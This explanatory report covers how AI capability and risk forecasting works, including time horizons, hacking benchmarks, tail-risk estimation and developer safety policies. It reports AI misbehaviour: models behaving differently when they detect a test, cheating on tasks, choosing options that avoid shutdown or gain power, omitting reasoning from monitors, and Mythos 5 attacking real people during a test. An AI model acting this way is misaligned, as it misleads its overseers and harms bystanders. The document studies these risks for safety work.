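A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version for an 80% success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure:

1. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that checks the result.
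2. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
3. The model attempts each task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

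The horizon is the time t at which p is 50%, where log₂ t = α/β. If the fit gives α = 3.54 and β = 0.6, the model has a horizon of about 60 minutes. It would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, and its horizon at 80% reliability would be 12 minutes. The calculation does not use the time the model itself takes.

GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

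METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and predicted held-out results more accurately. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

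### How the trends changed speed

When METR introduced the time horizon in early 2025, it was doubling about every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, uses METR's results to calculate a newer doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, at 80% reliability. Over two years, the horizon would become 11 times as long at the older rate and 52 times as long at the newer one.

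Epoch AI found a similar change in its index, which has risen 90% faster since April 2024. The best score rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about 4 points a year. A forecaster who extended that trend to November 2025 would have predicted a best score of 134. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, a level the old trend would not have reached for nearly another five years.

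Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves that might describe how AI capabilities change over time, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and a programming test called WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the early results and checked their predictions up to a year ahead, with six months as the main test. It then added one more result and repeated the process.

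Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

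The two lines fit the past data well, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second one, because no company had yet released a reasoning model.

### Whether every point is the same size

To say that AI progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale for AI. Epoch's index uses an equation with an S-shaped curve, which determines how far apart two models score. Other curves fit the benchmark results about as well, and using one of them would change the distances between models but rarely their order.

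Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If every extra minute meant an equal gain in ability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds that the horizon roughly doubles each time a model solves another 6% of METR's tasks, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired.

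Lewis also suspects that the 2024 acceleration may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. If researchers write tests for the skills that the newest models are best at, an index can rise faster even while general ability improves at a steady rate.

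METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions, and most of the rest require several actions in sequence. Small gains in reliability compound over a sequence, as with Schaeffer and colleagues' 20-step answers. According to Lewis, the horizon starts to rise faster at about the point where models move from single-action tasks to multi-step ones.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark throughout, shows no bend, which is consistent with this evidence but also with Epoch's explanation. The distinction matters less to a safety team than it seems, because a break-in is also a chain of steps, and faster progress on such chains would help attackers even if ability in some broader sense had not accelerated.

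Unequal steps do not rule out forecasting either. Someone who wants to know when models will score 90% on a test can extend any line that has stayed straight, whatever its units, but the line may not stay straight.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, using its own version of the capability index. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which is roughly five months of progress at that rate.

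Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to tell whether a single score above the trend line is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. If the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1 point above the old trend line.

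METR's measure could not settle the question because its tasks were too easy for Mythos Preview. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, so a doubling time of 4.2 months would have given about 17 hours by April. The interval runs from half of that to more than three times as much, so Mythos Preview could have been below the trend, on it or far above it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart of time horizons ended with this model in May 2026.

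On April 7, before METR tested Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours. Donahue fitted a line relating benchmark scores to time horizons for earlier models, then applied it to Mythos Preview's benchmark scores. The forecast was about as accurate as METR's test could confirm, but it required scores from the finished model, so Anthropic could not have used it as a warning before training.

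By November 2026, the highest score on Epoch's index was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level. A year earlier the best score had been 154. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year for the period since September 2024, it would have risen to 168. The best score was therefore about five months ahead of even the faster trend, assuming later updates to the index have not changed the older scores.

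### A forecast of hacking scores

Hacking is the best test so far of whether forecasters can use trends in AI capability scores to foresee a dangerous capability, because they made specific predictions about hacking and models then improved at it quickly.

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast in early 2025. They chose Cybench, a set of tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors look for a weakness in a program and exploit it. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

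The forecast had two steps. The first used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and the team fitted a straight line to the best ratings over time. In the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its Cybench score. The line predicts a rating for any future date, and the curve converts that rating into a Cybench score.

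They made two versions. The low one used their own tests, which gave models a few simple tools. The high one added the best published results, usually from groups that had worked harder to get good performance out of a model.

To backtest the method, the team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted the method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. This was a fairly weak check, because some test periods lasted only two months and the six benchmarks covered skills such as following instructions, mathematics and science questions. None of them involved hacking, or any other task in which a model acts on its own over many steps.

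The table compares the forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. It also includes the median answers from a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing software faults, and RE-Bench is a test of AI research engineering on which a human expert scores 1.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
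|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% (low) or 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (low) or 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, an error well beyond what was typical in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The curve between their January and December figures reaches 82% in about July 2026, so models reached that score roughly half a year early. The high forecast for software faults was too optimistic, so the method did not always err in the same direction.

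The team had pointed out the most likely cause in advance. Nearly all the models in their data predated reasoning models, which they warned could improve faster than forecast. The warning was right, but their method could not quantify it.

People did no better than the formula. Epoch looked at the reasons a few dozen survey respondents gave and found two likely mistakes. Some relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many others expected companies to keep high hacking scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. Forecasting a published score requires predicting what companies will publish as well as what their models can do.

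### Time horizons for hacking

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking, using five benchmarks with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. In July 2025 the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed the study's weaknesses: each model had only one try at each task, many of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests.

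Lyptus Research did a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from early 2026, completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours.

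These two studies give similar growth rates since 2024 but very different horizons. At Peters's rate, a horizon of 6 minutes in July 2025 would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus found a horizon 11 times as long. Models may have improved faster than Peters's trend, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks, the estimates of human time and the limits on how much text a model could produce. Predicting when models will be able to do, for example, a week of expert hacking requires an accurate starting point as well as a doubling time, and the starting point is uncertain by as much as a factor of ten.

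AISI's estimates of how fast the hacking horizon was growing were unstable. The institute measures the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, which made the trend look solid.

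The next two models that AISI reported on, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were both far above it. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Because AISI had no harder tasks, it could not tell how long the models' horizons were. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon at all.

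AISI's estimates of the trend changed little when it left out individual models. This showed that no single result determined the trend, but it was not evidence that the next model would follow it. Flutter testers face the same problem when they use low-speed readings to predict how an aircraft will behave at higher speeds.

### What arrived in 2026

AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against small company networks. These attacks are closer to real hacking than separate puzzles are. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it. AISI gave several models up to 10 million tokens each. The average number of steps they completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run, with a larger token budget, reached step 22.

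At that average pace, models would have gained about one step every two months. Instead, a later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in these tests, but in the earlier comparison a tenfold increase in tokens had improved results by at most 59%. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial plant, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

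AISI had earlier tested a weaker version with the same name. A forecast that plots scores against release dates cannot account for a model that improves between releases.

Beginners can also do more with these systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes trials in which people had eight hours to attempt hacking tasks with help from an August 2025 chatbot. The harder tasks were very difficult, even for participants with some security background. By 2026, people with no such background could solve all of those tasks with an AI agent, which carries out the steps itself.

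Developers responded once they had the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Two months later, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release.

By the end of 2025, the trends were a useful general warning that hacking ability was growing quickly and that models would probably do expert work before long. They did not show that models would reach that level in the spring of 2026, or that one new model would be able to finish an attack that every earlier model had only partly completed. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

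### The record of AI forecasters

Underestimates like the one for Cybench have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. Superforecasters are people with the best records of predicting world events.

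| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

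Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

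Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. First, nobody could be sure in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. Second, forecasters mistakenly treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of 2 points and expects another 2 will forecast far too low.

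This record does not justify adding a few months to every forecast. Respondents to the survey that Epoch scored did fairly well one year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They were recruited from a newsletter about AI and expected fast progress, so their success may be partly due to the period, and they would have looked less accurate if progress had slowed.

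### From a score to real harm

Forecasting a score is useful for safety only if developers also know which scores are dangerous. A flutter tester who extends a damping curve knows before the flight that the danger begins where damping reaches zero. No one has found a corresponding value for Cybench or for a hacking time horizon, so a developer who had perfectly forecast a score of 82% still could not have known from the forecast whether that score was safe.

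The survey included a few questions that came closer to this. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025.

| Area | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Models acting on their own | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

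Three questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, but the mistake about weapons is informative because the forecasters had a reasonable view of what models could do and misjudged which ability would matter. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and that is what happened.

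Measuring a model does not always settle the question either. OpenAI could run any test it wanted on GPT-5.3-Codex but could not establish whether the model had reached the High level.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to link benchmark scores to the damage attackers do. It first uses records from police, government agencies and security companies to estimate how much damage attackers would do with AI that cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task. It then uses benchmark results to estimate how much damage more capable AI adds. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each part and could change the numbers, so the result depends partly on judgment. The model does make its assumptions visible, and people could test it against later attacks if they had good records of how attackers used AI.

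Real attacks differ from the tests in ways that could make the danger smaller or larger. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Real defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, which RAND notes is left out of tests that measure only attack. But AISI's time horizons understate what a determined attacker could do, because the institute uses simple tools and a low token limit.

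When harm occurs also depends on who can get the model. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well on 70 hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. A company can restrict its own model or watch how customers use it, but it can't do either with someone else's model running on an attacker's computer. If that gap holds, defenders have about four months after a hacking ability first appears before anyone can download a model that has it.

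## Predicting rare harmful behaviour from limited tests

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will do something harmful, as well as what it can do. The developer can test the finished model, but only on a tiny fraction of the requests it will receive. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical test with the billions of requests a model may process every day.

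### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, at random. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| Requests | Chance of at least one harmful answer | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 1,000 |

If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, 10,000 tests would probably find none, but the first billion requests from the public would produce about 1,000. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 tests only rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence), and a model with that rate would give about 300,000 harmful answers per billion requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent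 once the public uses a model.

### Measuring how close each request comes

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Developers therefore learn more by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each request than by checking a single answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the *elicitation probability*.

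Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

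The elicitation probability can serve as a warning, much as damping does in a flutter test. A model will almost always pass a single test with a request that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of eliciting harmful behaviour, but that request is much closer to producing a failure than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

### Extending the tail

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probability of producing harmful behaviour, and a larger number of requests will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, predict how much worse by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

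The method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every request in the test, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of requests:

   highest score in n requests ≈ c + d × ln n

3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

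The fit determines c and d. The invented figures below show how it works for a test of 1,000 requests. The ten highest scores range from the level that one request in 100 reaches to the level that one in 1,000 reaches, so the first two rows are measured and the others are extrapolated from the line.

| Requests (n) | Highest score | Probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
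| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.48 | 1 in 79 |

Measurement errors grow in this forecast too. If the developer had measured 1 in 100,000 in the second row instead of 1 in 32,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 340, so a threefold error in one measurement would become a ninefold error in the forecast. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues warn that the result still depends on which requests are in the test.

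The straight line is also an assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and the line is correct for only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with scaling laws, since searching more requests for the most harmful one resembles training for longer. Like the flutter margin, the method fits a curve whose shape comes from theory, but it is less certain that the theory applies.

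Developers can use the line to estimate the chance that at least one of n requests produces a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single request is very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests about each substance, then measured the probability that Anthropic's models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They made forecasts from small groups of requests and checked them against separate, much larger groups.

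In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted probability for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sizes, including forecasts from only 100 requests, it was that close 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In forecasts from 1,000 requests to 90,000, the average error was a factor of 16. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 300 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make little practical difference. More reassuringly, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

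The second experiment tested for *misaligned* choices, in which a model pursues something its developer does not want. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, protect it from being shut down or move its parameters elsewhere. The team then forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned option under any of the prompts.

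| Questions | Average error of the tail method | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Those where no tested prompt made the misaligned option the likelier one | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The second row is the more useful test, because a developer who has already seen the bad behavior does not need a forecast to know it can happen. The method's advantage is much smaller in that row. Jones and colleagues add that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

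The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers to each request and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would produce that information more than half the time.

### What has to stay the same

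The forecast assumes that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests. Ordinary users' requests may come close to that mix if the developer builds the test from past conversations. Attackers' requests are less likely to, because attackers change them when the first ones fail. Small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

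The model must also stay the same. Further training changes the probabilities, so a developer has to measure them again after each update. For the same reason, this method cannot predict the behaviour of a model that has not yet been trained.

The experiments also tested extrapolation only to groups at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to hold that far, but could not check because it would have taken too many requests.

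Within these limits, the method has a control variable that the developer can raise in steps, which most AI forecasts lack. The developer can release a model to a few users, measure the highest elicitation probabilities in their requests, update the line and then decide whether to admit more users. Jones and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the developer keeps measuring after release and forecasts how much longer the model can run at low risk.

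### Cheaper and more precise estimates

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to the same request. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly used the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. This measure misses every other way of giving the same information.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it:

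estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one does so half the time. In 500 answers, the original model would probably give no harmful ones, while the altered model would give about 250. Each harmful answer counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000.

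On the models the team tested, the method matched the results of brute-force repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Using its estimates, the team also closely predicted the worst request in a group it had not yet examined. But this was an easy test, because the new group was only a little over twice the size of the old one, and the team had split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests. All the models were small and open, and none reasoned at length before answering.

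The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior without that access. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training the AI agents themselves so that Jones and colleagues' method can forecast their worst failures more accurately.

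### When a model recognizes a test

A language model may detect that a situation looks artificial, infer that it is in a test and act differently. The test then no longer represents real use, even if the developer has chosen the right mix of topics. Wings and reactors don't react to being tested in this way. A wing flutters at the same speed whether or not engineers are measuring it. A misplaced detector can give a reactor crew a false reading, but the core does not change its behavior because someone is monitoring it.

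Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a test that AISI ran before the model's release, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is testing them.

In its own behavioral tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for cases where treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

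This effect can be larger than every other error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it does not treat as possible tests, and in none of the others. If it treats 96% of test runs as possible tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.08%. If it treats only 10% of real tasks that way, the rate in use will be 1.8%, more than 20 times higher. Running more tests would make the 0.08% estimate more precise but no closer to 1.8%, and a tail forecast based on those tests would be wrong too.

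Even the direction of the effect differs between experiments. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

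Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A developer therefore cannot correct for test recognition by multiplying every measured rate by a fixed safety factor, as drug developers do with doses.

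Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

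Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, which would make the models safer in real use. The other is that they realized they were in a test, in which case they might not be safer in real use.

### What developers do about it

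One remedy is to make tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published in June 2026, OpenAI takes real conversations with a recent model, removes the identifying details and has the new model respond in the old one's place. This also makes the test requests more representative. But the method is poor at measuring very rare events. Replaying 100,000 conversations would miss a one-in-a-million failure about 90% of the time. Developers could try to estimate the risk of such failures by measuring each replayed conversation's elicitation probability (the chance that it produces the failure) and extrapolating from the highest values, though they would need to sample many answers to each conversation.

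Replaying is harder for agents, which use tools such as file systems and web browsers, because a model may detect that a tool is simulated. A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* points out that tools also produce errors and other surprises in real use, which may lead a model to infer incorrectly that it is being tested.

Researchers can also change whether a model believes it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers took reasoning where a model had recognized a test and removed the part that showed this. The model then acted covertly more often. Such experiments roughly show how much a test understates harmful behaviour, but they depend on finding every sign of recognition, including any that the model does not write down.

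Anthropic tries to reduce the effect through training. Its guidelines for Claude's behaviour include acting consistently whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. OpenAI has begun to track directly how behaviour differs between tests and real use. That should improve the next forecast, but data from real use is available only after a model is deployed.

Developers also monitor the actions and written reasoning of models in use, to stop failures that the tests missed. In AISI's December 2 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they more reliably leave something out of it when told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against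 misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

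## How AI developers set thresholds and estimate risk

AI companies have to decide when to strengthen their safeguards without a reliable forecast of what the next model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary framework for making this decision. The frameworks describe capability thresholds in words and set out what the company intends to do once a model reaches them. Building safeguards takes time, so each company needs some margin between the first warning and the threshold.

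### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had the safety margin most like those used in engineering. It measured the margin in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods. Anthropic planned to test its models each time effective compute rose fourfold. It also planned to make the warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them with at most a sixth of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous.

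Suppose a model with an effective compute of 10²⁵ operations narrowly fails the warning test. The next test comes at 4 × 10²⁵. If the buffer is right, the danger begins no lower than about 6 × 10²⁵, so the company gets its warning before reaching that level.

To set the test at the right level, Anthropic needed to know how much ability a sixfold increase adds. After a year, it reported that it could not predict this confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

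The second version of the policy, published in October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer. Snell and colleagues' work on fine-tuning suggests how hard it was to predict abilities that far ahead. They predicted ordinary skills, such as school mathematics, using models with between a quarter and a half of the compute needed for those skills to appear. A sixfold buffer requires predicting dangerous abilities from models with about a sixth of the compute needed.

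### The margins in current frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, describes an argument that a developer should be able to make for each threshold, and contains no numerical buffer. One threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. A developer whose model reaches it should argue convincingly that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

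The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic now promises a delay only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

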